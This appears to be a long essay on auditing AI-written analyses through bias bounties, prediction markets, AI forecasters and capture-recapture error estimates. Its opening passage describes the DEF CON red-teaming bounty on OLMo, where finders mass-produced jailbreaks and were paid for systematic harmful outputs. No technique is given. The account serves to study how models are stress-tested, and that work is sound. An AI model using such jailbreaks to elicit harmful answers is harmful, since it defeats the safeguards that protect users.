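The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because the hacker had shown only a single bad answer. Any language model gives a bad answer now and then, and the panel wanted evidence of a systematic flaw. Many hackers weren't used to collecting that kind of evidence, so on the first day the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic failure.

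People could easily mass-produce jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. This frustrated one security engineer who had relied on them, but after several talks with the panel he produced systematic evidence and earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments, so an organiser should probably limit small payments instead of abolishing them.

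Even with a written description, the panel struggled to decide what counted as harmful. Some answers were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and others were taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. The panel had to consult legal experts on some reports. It also found that it had connected OLMo to its safety filter more loosely than intended, so some finders were reporting the effects of the panel's mistake.

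Spot checks showed that some finders' arguments didn't match their own data. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so finders couldn't hide the attempts in which OLMo behaved well. Someone who accuses an analysis of bias should likewise have to list every sentence or study they checked, including those that don't support the accusation.

OLMo's description implied that it could be used for legal advice. One policy researcher showed that it readily gave such advice, and that some of it was invented. The panel responded by changing the description to rule out legal advice. This helped users, but it also shows how an organiser can settle a complaint by promising less. Similarly, the publisher of a lopsided analysis could add a line saying that it isn't a comprehensive review. To prevent this, the organiser should judge each error report by the standards that applied when the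 report arrived.

### Bias bounties since then

The US Department of Defense also ran a bias bounty on a language model in 2024, with $24,000 in prizes. Keith Hoodlet won $9,000 for showing, among other things, that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit led by Chowdhury, held three contests that year, each with about $10,000 in prizes. In the easiest part of its first contest, it scored sets of prompts by how many bad answers they produced and how varied the prompts were, so entrants gained less by repeating one trick.

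Humane Intelligence's next contest, on accessibility, ran from 6 October to 7 November 2025 with separate tracks for data and design, according to the organisation's *Insights*. It doesn't appear to have published the winners or their findings. It has since stopped hosting its own contests and is moving them to Zindi, a platform for data science competitions, partly to cut costs by standardising how it scores entries. No results from 2026 seem to be public either, so the later contests add little evidence about which rubrics work.

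### Slanted evidence and missing facts

The organiser of a bounty on an analysis could start as the OLMo team did, by publishing what the analysis is supposed to achieve, so that finders have something specific to test. The organiser might promise that the analysis cites every study that meets certain criteria, uses "likely" only for probabilities above 60%, and includes any known fact that would change the recommendation.

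Suppose an analysis recommends a congestion charge and cites nine studies, eight of which found that such charges reduce traffic. A finder repeats the search using the analysis's own criteria and finds 30 eligible studies, of which only 15 found a reduction. If someone had picked nine of the 30 at random, the chance of getting at least eight favourable ones would be about 0.7%.

An analysis may cite mostly favourable studies because they are better, so a finder who alleges slant should list all the relevant studies and show that the omitted ones are about as reliable as those cited. The organiser can repeat the search and ask a specialist to rate the studies without seeing their results. If quality doesn't explain the selection, the organiser should pay the finder, even if every citation is accurate.

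The organiser could ask anyone who reports an omission to write the missing passage, much as Globus-Harris and colleagues ask for a better model. This rules out complaints that nobody could fix, such as the absence of data that no one has collected. To test whether the omission matters, the organiser could ask six people who know the field to read the analysis and write down what they would recommend. Three would then read the missing passage, the other three would read a true but unimportant one, and all six would answer again.

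The organiser could pay if at least two people in the first group changed their recommendation and nobody in the second did. Six people are too few for a precise test, but the comparison helps show whether people changed their minds only because someone asked them to reconsider. The test would take several hours of expert time, so it makes sense only for omissions that already look serious.

### A pattern across 40 claims

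Overconfident wording is harder to prove from one sentence. A source may say that a policy "could" save money while the analysis says it "will". One such slip hardly matters, but if they occur throughout, readers will trust the conclusion too much.

Suppose a finder complains of overstatement in an analysis of a hospital merger. The complaint covers all 125 sentences that predict an effect of the merger and cite a source. If the organiser tolerates overstatement in 10% of such sentences, an acceptable analysis could still contain about 12 overstated ones. A finder could make that analysis look terrible by listing all 12, so a list of examples isn't enough to show that the analysis exceeds the limit.

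The organiser could use this acceptance rule:

1. The finder submits the rule for picking out sentences, five examples of overstatement, and a way to reword such sentences.
2. The organiser checks the examples and continues if at least four are overstated.
3. The organiser draws 40 of the other 120 sentences at random.
4. Two judges separately compare each sentence with its source. A sentence counts as overstated only if both judges say so.
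5. The organiser accepts the report if at least eight of the 40 sentences are overstated and the new wording corrects more sentences than it spoils.

The last condition stops a finder from winning by adding "possibly" to every sentence. Suppose 12 of the 40 sentences are overstated. If the new wording fixes ten of them but makes three accurate sentences too weak, the net gain is seven and the report passes.

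The threshold of eight separates bad analyses from acceptable ones fairly well. If the judges make no mistakes, the chances of reaching it are:

| Overstated sentences among the 120 | Chance that at least 8 of the 40 are overstated |
|---|---|
| 6 (5%) | 0% |
| 12 (10%) | 1.4% |
| 24 (20%) | 59% |
| 36 (30%) | 97% |

The rule requires two judges to agree because real judges make mistakes. If a single judge got 10% of sentences wrong, an analysis with an acceptable 10% rate of overstatement would fail the test about 45% of the time. With two judges whose mistakes are independent, that falls to about 1%, although the chance of catching an analysis with a 30% rate also falls, to about 85%. Two judges who tend to make the same mistakes would do worse.

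A finder could also try many rules until one passed by luck. With a 1.4% chance each time, someone who submitted 50 unrelated rules about an acceptable analysis would have about a 50% chance of winning at least once. The organiser could prevent this by limiting each finder to two attempts.

At 15 minutes a sentence and $50 an hour, the two judges would cost $1,000. Paying the finder another $1,000 brings the total to $2,000, or about $56 per overstated sentence if 36 of the 120 are overstated. That is good value if the organiser then corrects them all. The reward for a single overstatement should be much smaller, perhaps $10, unless a conclusion depends on it. If it were $100, the finder could make $3,600 by reporting the 36 sentences separately, instead of $1,000 for reporting them together.

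### Do rubrics reward what is easy to score?

Critics of rubrics can point to the narrow range of people who win. Kucenko and colleagues found that four of the five bias bounty programmes they studied were open to the public, yet the winners mostly had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. In a 2022 contest with $16,000 in prizes, the nonprofit Bias Buccaneers asked people to build software that guesses skin tone, gender and age from a picture of a face. It scored entries on accuracy, how much accuracy differed between groups, and the efficiency of the code, so an argument that software shouldn't guess people's gender at all would have earned no points.

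Kulynych raised a similar worry about the contest he had won. He told ZDNet that looking for bias "pre-supposes that the system should exist", and that companies could use bounties to make harmful systems look respectable. The rule for the hospital merger has the same weakness. Outsiders can use it to show that the savings are exaggerated, but not that the analysis should have covered the option of keeping the hospitals separate.

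Judges would still have preferences without a rubric, but those preferences would be harder to predict, and finders already rank unclear rules among their worst problems. An organiser that publishes every score with a short reason at least lets people see what it has been rewarding. It can then change the rubric before the next analysis if all the money is going to people who count words.

An organiser can also pay for criticisms that the rubric misses. Twitter set aside $2,000 of its $7,000 for the most innovative and most general entries. An organiser could reserve about a quarter of its budget for the most important criticism of any kind and let an outside panel choose the winner. The panel's choice would be subjective, but the organiser would know the cost in advance.

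The organiser could also do some of the measuring, rather than leaving it all to finders. Kulynych accepted that a one-week contest might produce false positives, but liked that it encouraged people to report as many harms as possible early on. A retired nurse may know that the merger analysis underestimates how long it takes to move a ward, but not how to draw a random sample. The organiser could pay the nurse $50 for a specific, plausible lead, have an analyst test it, and pay the rest of the reward if the nurse is right. This would cost more per report, and the organiser would have to limit the number of leads from each person, as the DEF CON panel learned with its $50 payments.

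## Can prediction markets decide which claims get checked?

A retired nurse who doubts a claim about a hospital merger, but can't prove it wrong, could bet against it instead of writing a report. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Here each contract would pay $1 if an expert check found a particular claim false. If the contract trades at 30 cents, the traders together put the chance that the claim is false at about 30%. An organiser who can afford to check only 100 of 500 claims could start with those whose contracts have the highest prices.

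Nobody seems to have used prediction markets to decide which claims to check in an AI-generated analysis. The closest evidence comes from science, where researchers have bet on whether a team repeating a published study with new data would get a similar result.

### How well scientists' bets predict replications

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran markets on 44 psychology studies that other teams were repeating. They gave each trader $100 to bet with, and about 45 people took part in each of two rounds. The teams finished 41 of the replications in time. Counting a price above 50% as a prediction that the study would replicate, the markets were right about 29 of them, or 71%. The average answer in a survey before trading was right for 58%.

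The markets' 71% accuracy is only a modest improvement on predicting that every finding would fail, which would have been right 61% of the time because only 16 of the 41 findings replicated. But an organiser needs a ranking more than yes-or-no predictions, and most of the findings with low prices did fail to replicate.

Later work found that markets were informative but not much better than surveys. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* pooled the data from Dreber and colleagues with those from three other projects, for 103 findings in all. The correlation with the actual outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for survey answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found weaker correlations of 0.43 for prices and 0.26 for the survey.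 Their traders were also too optimistic, expecting 70% of the findings to replicate when 57% did. That optimism wouldn't matter much to an organiser who used the prices only to rank claims.

The largest test was part of SCORE, a programme on the credibility of social science funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One SCORE team, Replication Markets, offered more than $100,000 in prizes for trading with play money, according to *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019). Another, repliCATS, had groups discuss each claim before giving a forecast. Together they covered 3,000 papers, but Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, had only 37 strong replications to test them against. The market forecasts were right for 73% of these and the discussion groups' for 68%. (An announcement in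 April gave 78% and 76%, using whichever measure made each method look best.)

The two methods ranked findings equally well. Given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, each method had a 76% chance of rating the replicated finding higher.

Suppose a market could rank the claims in an analysis that well, and 20 of the 500 claims are false. If the ratings of false and sound claims follow bell curves of equal width, the 100 most suspicious claims would include about 11 of the false ones, compared with about four in a random 100. The organiser would still miss about nine false claims among the 400 left unchecked.

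Prediction markets on an analysis might do better than markets on replications, because traders can look up a citation before betting on it but can't know how a replication will turn out until someone runs it. But then the organiser is paying traders to check claims, much as it would with a bounty.

### The automated market maker

A market on 500 claims would have few traders per claim, and someone who wanted to bet might find nobody to bet against. The replication markets solved this with a computer program, called an automated market maker, that is always ready to trade. It sets prices by a formula known as the logarithmic scoring rule. If traders have bought $s$ more contracts than they have sold, the next one costs

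$$p=\frac{e^{s/b}}{e^{s/b}+1}.$$

The price starts at 50 cents and rises with each purchase, at a rate controlled by $b$, which the organiser chooses. With a $b$ of $50, moving the price from 50 to 90 cents takes about 110 contracts and costs about $80. If the claim is false, those contracts pay $110, so the traders make about $29 at the organiser's expense. If the claim is sound, the organiser keeps the $80.

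In general, traders pay $b\ln\frac{1+e^{s/b}}{2}$ for the first $s$ contracts. If the claim is false, the organiser owes them $s$ dollars, and its loss is

$$s-b\ln\frac{1+e^{s/b}}{2}=b\ln(2p).$$

The price can't go above 100%, so the loss can't exceed $b\ln 2$. The same limit applies if traders bet that the claim is sound. If $b$ is $50, the limit is about $35 a claim, or about $17,300 for 500 claims.

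The limit also determines how much research the organiser pays for. At $50 an hour, $35 pays for about 42 minutes of work per claim, shared among everyone who trades on it. Traders can earn more only by winning money from each other. Setting $b$ to $5 would cut the maximum total loss to about $1,700 but pay for only four minutes per claim.

Starting every price at 50% is wasteful when most claims are sound. Traders could make about $33 on each sound claim by pushing its price down to 4%, and the organiser would learn little new. If prices start at 4% instead, the organiser can lose at most $2 on a sound claim and $161 on a false one. With 20 false claims among the 500, the maximum total loss falls to about $4,200. If 27% of the claims are false, as among the risky ones that Huang and colleagues tested, it rises to about $22,500.

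Whether the market is worth paying for depends on the cost of a check. If a check takes 15 minutes and costs $12.50, the organiser can check all 500 claims for $6,250 and has little use for a market. If a check takes three hours and costs $150, checking everything costs $75,000. Checking the 100 most suspicious claims would cost $15,000, plus up to $4,200 for the market, and find about 11 false ones. Spending the same $19,200 on checking randomly chosen claims would find about five.

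An organiser that wants people to trade without risking their own money also has to give them money to trade with, as Dreber and colleagues did. A survey may be simpler. Paying ten people $50 an hour to spend a minute on each claim would cost about $4,200, and the science results suggest that their average answers might rank the claims nearly as well as a market would. A market's advantage is that people can skip the claims they know nothing about.

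### Why checking only suspicious claims distorts the bets

Suppose the organiser checks every claim whose final price is at least 60% and refunds all bets on the rest. A trader finds good evidence that a claim priced at 80% is sound. With a $b$ of $50, betting the price down to 61% earns the trader about $33 if the check finds no error. Betting it down to 5%, the trader's own estimate, earns nothing, because the organiser then refunds the bet instead of checking the claim. The trader therefore stops at 61%, and the organiser spends $150 checking a claim that the trader already believed was sound.

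The rule also discourages people from betting on false claims that nobody suspects. A trader with $20 could raise the price of such a claim from 4% to about 36%. Unless others joined in, the organiser wouldn't check the claim, and the trader would just get the $20 back.

Someone who wanted to protect a false claim could also use the rule. Pushing the claim's price from 60% down to 10% takes about $90, which the organiser would refund after leaving the claim unchecked. The firm that wrote the analysis might tie up $90 for a few weeks to avoid an embarrassing correction.

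Random audits repair this by giving every claim some chance of a check. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains how to adjust the payouts. If a claim has a probability $\pi$ of being checked, each winning contract pays $1/\pi$ dollars, and contracts on unchecked claims pay nothing. A contract on a claim that is false with probability $f$ then pays on average

$$\pi\times f\times\frac{1}{\pi}=f,$$

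which doesn't depend on $\pi$. Traders no longer gain by keeping a price above the threshold, and the person protecting a false claim can't count on a refund. The guarantee covers a trader who bets only once, though. Someone who trades repeatedly might still mislead others at first and profit from their mistakes later.

The organiser could check the 100 most suspicious claims and 20 of the other 400 at random. Those 400 would each have a 5% chance of a check, and winning contracts on them would pay $20. The 20 extra checks would cost $3,000 and find about half a false claim on average, so their main purpose is to give traders a reason to price the 400 claims accurately.

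### A market that chose which studies to repeat

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tested this arrangement on 41 online social science experiments. They gave 162 researchers $50 each to trade contracts that paid out if a study replicated, and announced that they would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two of the other 17, chosen at random. A winning contract on one of the two random studies paid 8.5 times as much as usual, because each of the 17 had a 2-in-17 chance of being picked.

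Ten of the 12 studies with the highest market prices replicated, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest prices and neither of the two chosen at random. A team looking for unreliable studies would therefore have found eight by repeating the 12 with the lowest prices, compared with five or six at the overall failure rate.

The sample is too small to show how large the market's advantage would usually be, and the researchers call the difference "suggestive evidence". Prices also correlated only slightly better with the outcomes (0.505) than did the survey that traders had filled in beforehand (0.476), which paid nothing for accuracy. So the study supports using forecasts to choose what to check, but an organiser might get most of the benefit by asking people for probabilities instead of running a market.

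Traders also had to wait almost two years for their money, from November 2021 until the last replication finished in October 2023. An organiser that can check claims within a few weeks would attract traders more easily.

### The cost in variance

Scaling up the payouts keeps the average profit the same, but turns each bet into something like a lottery ticket. Suppose a trader buys 100 contracts for $30 and thinks the claim has a 50% chance of being false:

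| Chance of a check | Payout per winning contract | Chance of winning | Amount received | Average profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | 50% | $100 | $20 | $50 |
| 20% | $5 | 10% | $500 | $20 | $150 |
| 5% | $20 | 2.5% | $2,000 | $20 | $312 |
| 1% | $100 | 0.5% | $10,000 | $20 | $705 |

With a 5% chance of a check, the trader loses all $30 in 39 cases out of 40. Many people who would make the bet in the first row would refuse this one, even if they were sure of their opinion.

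Spreading the money over many claims helps, because a trader who made the same bet on 100 unrelated claims would have about a 92% chance of winning at least once. But the nurse may know about only one claim.

The organiser faces the same swings. It receives $30 and may owe $2,000, so the limit of $35 a claim no longer holds. Its average loss doesn't change, but a single unlucky audit could use up the budget. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) makes the same point about small probabilities, which bring "large worst-case losses" for whoever runs the market. The organiser could limit the number of contracts on each claim, or audit more claims and multiply the payouts by less.

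### Markets that settle without a check

Some claims are too expensive to check at all. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that settles without anyone learning the answer. Forecasters give their probabilities one after another, and each can see the earlier ones. After every forecast the market has some chance of closing, so with a 5% chance it would last for 20 forecasts on average. All but a few of the forecasters then receive a payment that depends on how close they were to the final forecast. If someone's forecast is $p$ and the final one is $r$, their score is

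$$r\ln p+(1-r)\ln(1-p).$$

A forecaster who expects $r$ to be 70% on average gets the best expected score by answering 70%. The design therefore rewards honesty if the final forecaster knows everything the earlier ones knew, has some further information, and reports honestly. In that case, an earlier forecaster who thinks a claim has a 70% chance of being false should also expect the final answer to be 70% on average. Because the closing time is random, nobody knows in advance whose forecast will be the last.

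The scheme can fail if later forecasters know less. If Chris Rudge had entered such a market on the book that Deloitte invented, he could have answered 99%, but later forecasters who didn't recognise the author might have gone back to 5%. At $50 per point, he would then have earned about $209 less than if he had answered 5%. He could have protected himself by publishing his reasons, but only if the others read and believed them.

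Forecasters might also settle on whatever answer looks most natural. If they all expect each other to say that a tidy footnote is fine, they can all score well by saying the same, without opening the source.

An ordinary market that settles at its own final price is worse. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls this a bubble, since a contract is worth only what the next trader will pay for it. One replication market settled this way after the replications ran late, and its prices turned out to be right for 75% of the findings. But its traders had expected real results to decide their payments, so its accuracy doesn't show that people would trade honestly if they knew no results were coming.

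An organiser could use a self-resolving market for questions that experts can't settle, such as whether a forecast for 2045 is too confident. For most factual claims, a small chance of a real check seems safer.

### AI forecasters as traders

AI forecasters are good enough in 2026 that an organiser could consider letting them do most of the trading. In Metaculus's forecasting contest, a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, which could easily have been chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found similar progress against superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

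Forecasting bots can also be cheap. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 111 outside bots competed for $50,000 in the spring contest by forecasting 297 questions, so the prizes came to about $1.50 per forecast. At that rate, ten bots could cover 500 claims for about $7,500. But the better systems search and reason for longer. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, found one slower and more expensive to use than an ordinary AI system.

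Adding more bots doesn't necessarily help. The team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored about 12 points worse than the professionals, while the ten best nearly matched them. A market should do better than a simple average, since bad traders lose money and then have less influence. But that takes many settled bets, and an organiser with one new analysis has none because no claims have been checked yet.

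It's also unclear how much AI forecasters can improve on an existing market price. *The copier line*, an August 2026 analysis of ForecastBench questions where forecasters could see a market price, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. Alexander, however, met the founder of a start-up whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting exchange Kalshi. Both can be true, because a trader needs to find only some wrong prices and can ignore the rest. But a new market on a pension report would have no good prices to copy, so AI forecasters would have to read the sources.

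The results on scientific claims are more mixed than those on news events. SCORE also tested three automated methods, including a market in which only bots traded. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that these methods failed to tell findings that would replicate from those that wouldn't. In a separate experiment, reviewed on PREreview, a market of trained software agents priced most findings between about 62% and 76% and predicted success for all 30 in the test. With prices this close together, an organiser has little reason to check one claim before another.

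Newer systems have done better. In the second round of a 2026 forecasting challenge, 78% of the findings that the automated entries rated highest replicated, compared with 33% of those they rated lowest. In the third round, which had only 41 findings, the figures were 61% and 29% (Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*). The gap in the first round was only four percentage points. The gaps in the second and third rounds are similar in size to the one in Holzmeister and colleagues' market, but the automated entries used no human traders.

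If an AI system can rank the claims, the organiser could ask it for 500 probabilities instead of running a market. A market is more useful if different people use different AI systems, or if human specialists can bet against the systems. If all the bots run on the same model, they will probably make the same mistakes, and a price near 0% or 100% will reflect one opinion repeated many times. Shared mistakes are especially likely if that model also wrote the analysis.

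### A price doesn't explain the error

Suppose an analysis claims that merging two hospitals will save $40 million a year, and traders put the chance that this is false at 85%. The source might not exist, the figure might cover five years instead of one, or the savings might be added up wrongly. The price doesn't distinguish between these errors, so an expert checker has to start from the beginning. Someone who reported the error for a bounty would tell the checker which page to open.

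Traders have a reason to hide their evidence until they have finished buying, because anyone who reads it can buy too. Afterwards they have a reason to share it, since they get paid only if the checker finds the error. The organiser could let them attach an explanation to a bet and keep it private until trading closes. Some will send misleading arguments to support bad bets, so the checker should treat the explanations as leads and still open the sources. The checker shouldn't be allowed to bet, just as Dreber and colleagues barred researchers from trading on the replications they were running.

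A price also leaves out how much a claim matters. If each check costs $150, a footnote with a 90% chance of being wrong isn't worth checking when correcting it is worth only $20, but a cost estimate with a 20% chance of being wrong is worth checking when correcting it is worth $2,000, because the expected benefit is $400. The organiser should multiply each price by the value of a correction before ranking the claims.

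Each question also needs careful wording. Experts sometimes find that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim, so traders need to know beforehand how such a result will settle their bets. Writing 500 clear questions would take over 40 hours at five minutes each, though an AI system could draft them.

Prediction markets are worst suited to omissions, because the organiser can list the claims an analysis makes but not the ones it left out. The organiser could open a market on whether a panel would find an omission serious enough to change the recommendation, and a price of 70% would be a good reason to convene the panel. But the panel would still have to work out what was missing. A nurse who knows how long it takes to move a ward, for example, would help the panel more by reporting that the analysis ignored it than by trading.

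## How can the organiser tell how many errors remain?

An organiser who receives few error reports can't conclude that the analysis has few errors. Perhaps hardly anyone looked, or people found errors and are holding them back.

A lack of reports is weak evidence that an analysis is free of errors unless the organiser knows how many people searched and how hard the errors were to notice. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an analysis contains one serious error, and nobody reports it for a month. If ten people searched and each had a 50% chance of noticing the error, the probability that it exists falls to 0.1%. If each had only a 5% chance, the probability falls to 37%. If there is also a 50% chance that nobody searched, those probabilities become 33% and 44%.

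### Estimating the total from the overlap

The organiser can estimate how many errors remain with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch some more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, credits the mathematician George Pólya with suggesting the method for proofreaders in 1975.

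Suppose a text contains $N$ errors. One checker notices each error with probability $p$ and finds $A$ of them, while another notices each with probability $q$ and finds $B$. On average $A$ is $pN$ and $B$ is $qN$. If the checkers work independently, the number $m$ that both find is about $pqN$, so

$$\frac{AB}{m}\approx\frac{pN\times qN}{pqN}=N.$$

Each checker's probability of finding an error cancels out of the estimate, so the organiser doesn't need to know how good the checkers are. If one checker finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 20 in common, the estimated total is $40\times30/20=60$. Together they have found 50 different errors, so about ten remain.

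That figure is rough. With these numbers, the usual 95% interval for the total is about 50 to 70, so anywhere from none to about 20 errors could remain. A small overlap makes the estimate much less stable. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) gives an example with catches of 41 and 62 frogs, six of them in both, which implies 424 frogs in the pond. If eight had been in both, the estimate would have been 318.

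Klazar proved that Pólya's formula is accurate for texts with enough errors, but the proof gives a very conservative threshold. If each checker notices half the errors, the text must contain about 29,500 errors to guarantee an estimate within 20% of the truth nine times in ten. The usual approximation puts the threshold at about 70.

### Why the estimate usually comes out too low

The formula works only if every error is equally easy to find. In the 100-error example, each checker finds about 32 errors, of which 30 are easy and two are hard. About 15 of these are found by both checkers, nearly all of them easy, so the estimated total is $32\times32/15$, or about 68. Together the checkers find 49 different errors, so the organiser would think that 19 remained, when the real number is 51.

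The second checker found 47% of the errors on the first checker's list, which makes it look as if the second checker found 47% of all the errors. The true share is 32%, because the first checker's list contains mostly easy errors. For two equally good checkers, the estimate is roughly

$$\frac{N}{1+v^2},$$

where $v$ is the standard deviation of the errors' findabilities divided by their average. Here $1+v^2$ is about 1.47.

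Geer passes on a remedy from earlier research on software reviews, which is to sort the errors into groups of similar difficulty and estimate the number in each group separately. This works well for the 60 easy errors, since $30\times30/15=60$. But nine times out of ten, the two checkers would find no hard errors in common, so the formula would require dividing by zero.

The estimate is much worse when checkers miss the same errors. If two people run the same AI system and it finds the same 32 errors both times, then $A$, $B$ and $m$ are all 32, and so is the estimated total. The organiser would think that no errors remained when there were still 68.

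Capture-recapture estimates can be badly wrong when the sources miss the same things. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used the method to estimate the number of actions AI agents had taken, based on incomplete logs, and compared the estimates with the true counts. In 277 test runs (another 23 were excluded because of technical problems), the 95% interval from two similar logs contained the true count only ten times, because the same outages had deleted records from both. When Theodoro combined those logs with a record of what the agents had changed by the end, the interval contained the true count 269 times. The failed estimates could not be identified from their results, so an organiser has to look for shared weaknesses in how the checkers work.

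Combining different methods can reduce the problem. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested two methods on work written by AI agents: an AI reviewer and a program that recalculated each number. Each caught most of the 16 errors that people had found, but they missed different ones.

If checkers specialise too much, the estimate is too high instead. Suppose an analysis has 60 citation errors and 40 calculation errors. One checker finds half of the citation errors and 5% of the calculation errors, and the other checker's rates are the reverse. They find 32 and 23 errors, but only two or three are the same, so the estimate is nearly 300 errors when there are 100. The organiser should therefore ask checkers with different skills to read the whole analysis.

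The organiser also has to remove false reports before making the estimate. If the first checker in the clean example had reported ten imaginary errors along with the 40 real ones, the estimate would have risen from 60 to 75. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect when they searched the text of a very long computer-checked proof for places where one file used something from another. About 82% of the matches were right, and the resulting estimate was 1.22 times the true number. Missed duplicates also inflate the estimate. If the organiser failed to recognise four of the 20 shared errors because the checkers had described them differently, the estimate would also rise from 60 to 75.

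### Chao's lower bound

When more than two people search, the organiser can use the number of finders for each error. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, describe a method that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1987. If finders have reported $n$ different errors, of which $f_1$ have exactly one finder and $f_2$ have exactly two, the total is probably at least

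$$n+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

The organiser can estimate how many errors nobody has found from $f_1$, the number found by exactly one person, and $f_2$, the number found by exactly two. If many people search and each error has an average of $\lambda$ finders, the numbers of errors with zero, one and two finders are in the ratio $1:\lambda:\lambda^2/2$, so the number with no finder is $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. If some errors are harder to find than others, the true number is higher on average, so the formula gives a lower bound.

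For the 100-error example, the expected results are:

| Expected finders | Errors found | With one finder | With two finders | Chao's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 20 | 16 | 76 |
| 30 | 91 | 13 | 10 | 100 |
| 46 | 96 | 9 | 11 | 100 |

With five finders, the bound is still 24 errors short. With 30, it is almost exactly right, but only because the example is so simple. By then the finders have together found every easy error, and the remaining errors are all equally hard to find.

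Suppose the analysis also has ten omissions that each finder has a 0.1% chance of noticing. After 46 people have searched, the bound is about 101, but the true total is now 110. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) warns that Chao's formula can severely underestimate a total when some things are much harder to find than others. An organiser can say that the analysis probably had at least 101 errors, but shouldn't say that only five remain.

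Errors that only one person has found also help predict whether more searching is worthwhile. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) gives a slightly cautious estimate of the chance that the next encounter with a software bug will involve an unknown one. It divides the number of bugs that users have met exactly once by the total number of encounters with bugs. In the 100-error example, five finders file about 160 correct reports, and 20 errors have only one finder, so about one in eight further reports would reveal a new error. After 46 finders and 1,470 reports, the figure falls to about one in 160. The organiser might then reasonably stop paying for general searches and hire a specialist.

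### How well this works on real documents

The best evidence comes from software teams, who inspect written specifications before anyone writes the program. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used software professionals' inspections of requirements documents in which the researchers already knew the number of defects. The researchers grouped the inspectors into many imaginary teams and compared the estimate from each team's lists with the actual number.

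The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was reliably within 20% of the true number. Chao's formula was among the most accurate on average, but its estimates were sometimes far too high. In *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, an earlier analysis of NASA documents, the formula's worst estimate was 307% too high with two inspectors and 120% too high with four. The formula also gives no estimate if no defect was found by exactly two inspectors, which happened to about 13% of the teams with two or three inspectors and 4% of the larger ones.

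Briand and colleagues preferred another formula, the jackknife, which also allows for some errors being easier to find than others but gave fewer extreme results with four inspectors. They suggested treating Chao's estimate with suspicion if it is more than about 50% above the estimates from other methods.

These results should carry over to written analyses better than most evidence from software, because the inspectors were reading ordinary prose. But each document had at most 29 known defects, and people seeking a bounty won't all read the whole text. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* concluded that researchers had tested the methods extensively but still needed experience of using them in practice.

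*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies capture-recapture to reports from online crowds of software testers, a setting more like a bounty. It treats successive batches of reports as separate catches, so an organiser could estimate how many errors remain without first assigning finders to teams. People's choices about what to report would still affect the estimate.

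### Paying for duplicates

An organiser who pays only the first person to report each error discourages the duplicate reports that these methods need. In the clean example, the second checker found 30 errors, 20 of which the first had already reported. If the second checker reports the ten new errors but only five of the old ones, the estimate becomes $40\times15/5=120$, twice the true number. If the checker leaves out all the old ones, the organiser can't calculate an estimate. Publishing a list of known errors also discourages duplicates.

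If the organiser kept reports private for 48 hours, some duplicate reports would still come in, but mainly from people who start early. Keeping them private for two weeks would give a better estimate of how many errors remain, but readers would wait longer for corrections. The organiser could correct urgent errors immediately and leave them out of the estimate.

The organiser could also pay a little for every duplicate report. At $5 each, this would cost about $480 with five finders and $6,900 with 46, plus the cost of matching the reports. Chao's formula uses only the number of errors found by exactly one person and the number found by exactly two, so the organiser could stop paying after the third report of each error. With 46 finders, the duplicate payments would then total at most $960.

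However, these payments give people a reason to report the same error again from a second account. If ten of the 20 errors with one finder were duplicated this way, Chao's bound for the five-finder case would fall from 76 to 66. The organiser would think fewer errors remained than actually did, so paying for duplicates makes identity checks more important.

The simplest method may be to pay four or five people a fixed fee to search separately before the bounty opens. They have no reason to leave out errors that others might have found, and the organiser knows how many people looked. Five people at $400 each would cost $2,000. The open bounty can then test their estimate of the total number of errors. If they estimate 76 and the bounty brings the number of confirmed errors to 90, the estimate was too low.

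### Planted errors

An organiser can also measure coverage by planting errors and recording where they are. If finders report 15 of 20 planted errors, they have presumably found about 75% of the real ones too. If they have reported 60 real errors, the total is probably about 80. This method doesn't need duplicate reports, but the planted errors must be as hard to find as the real ones.

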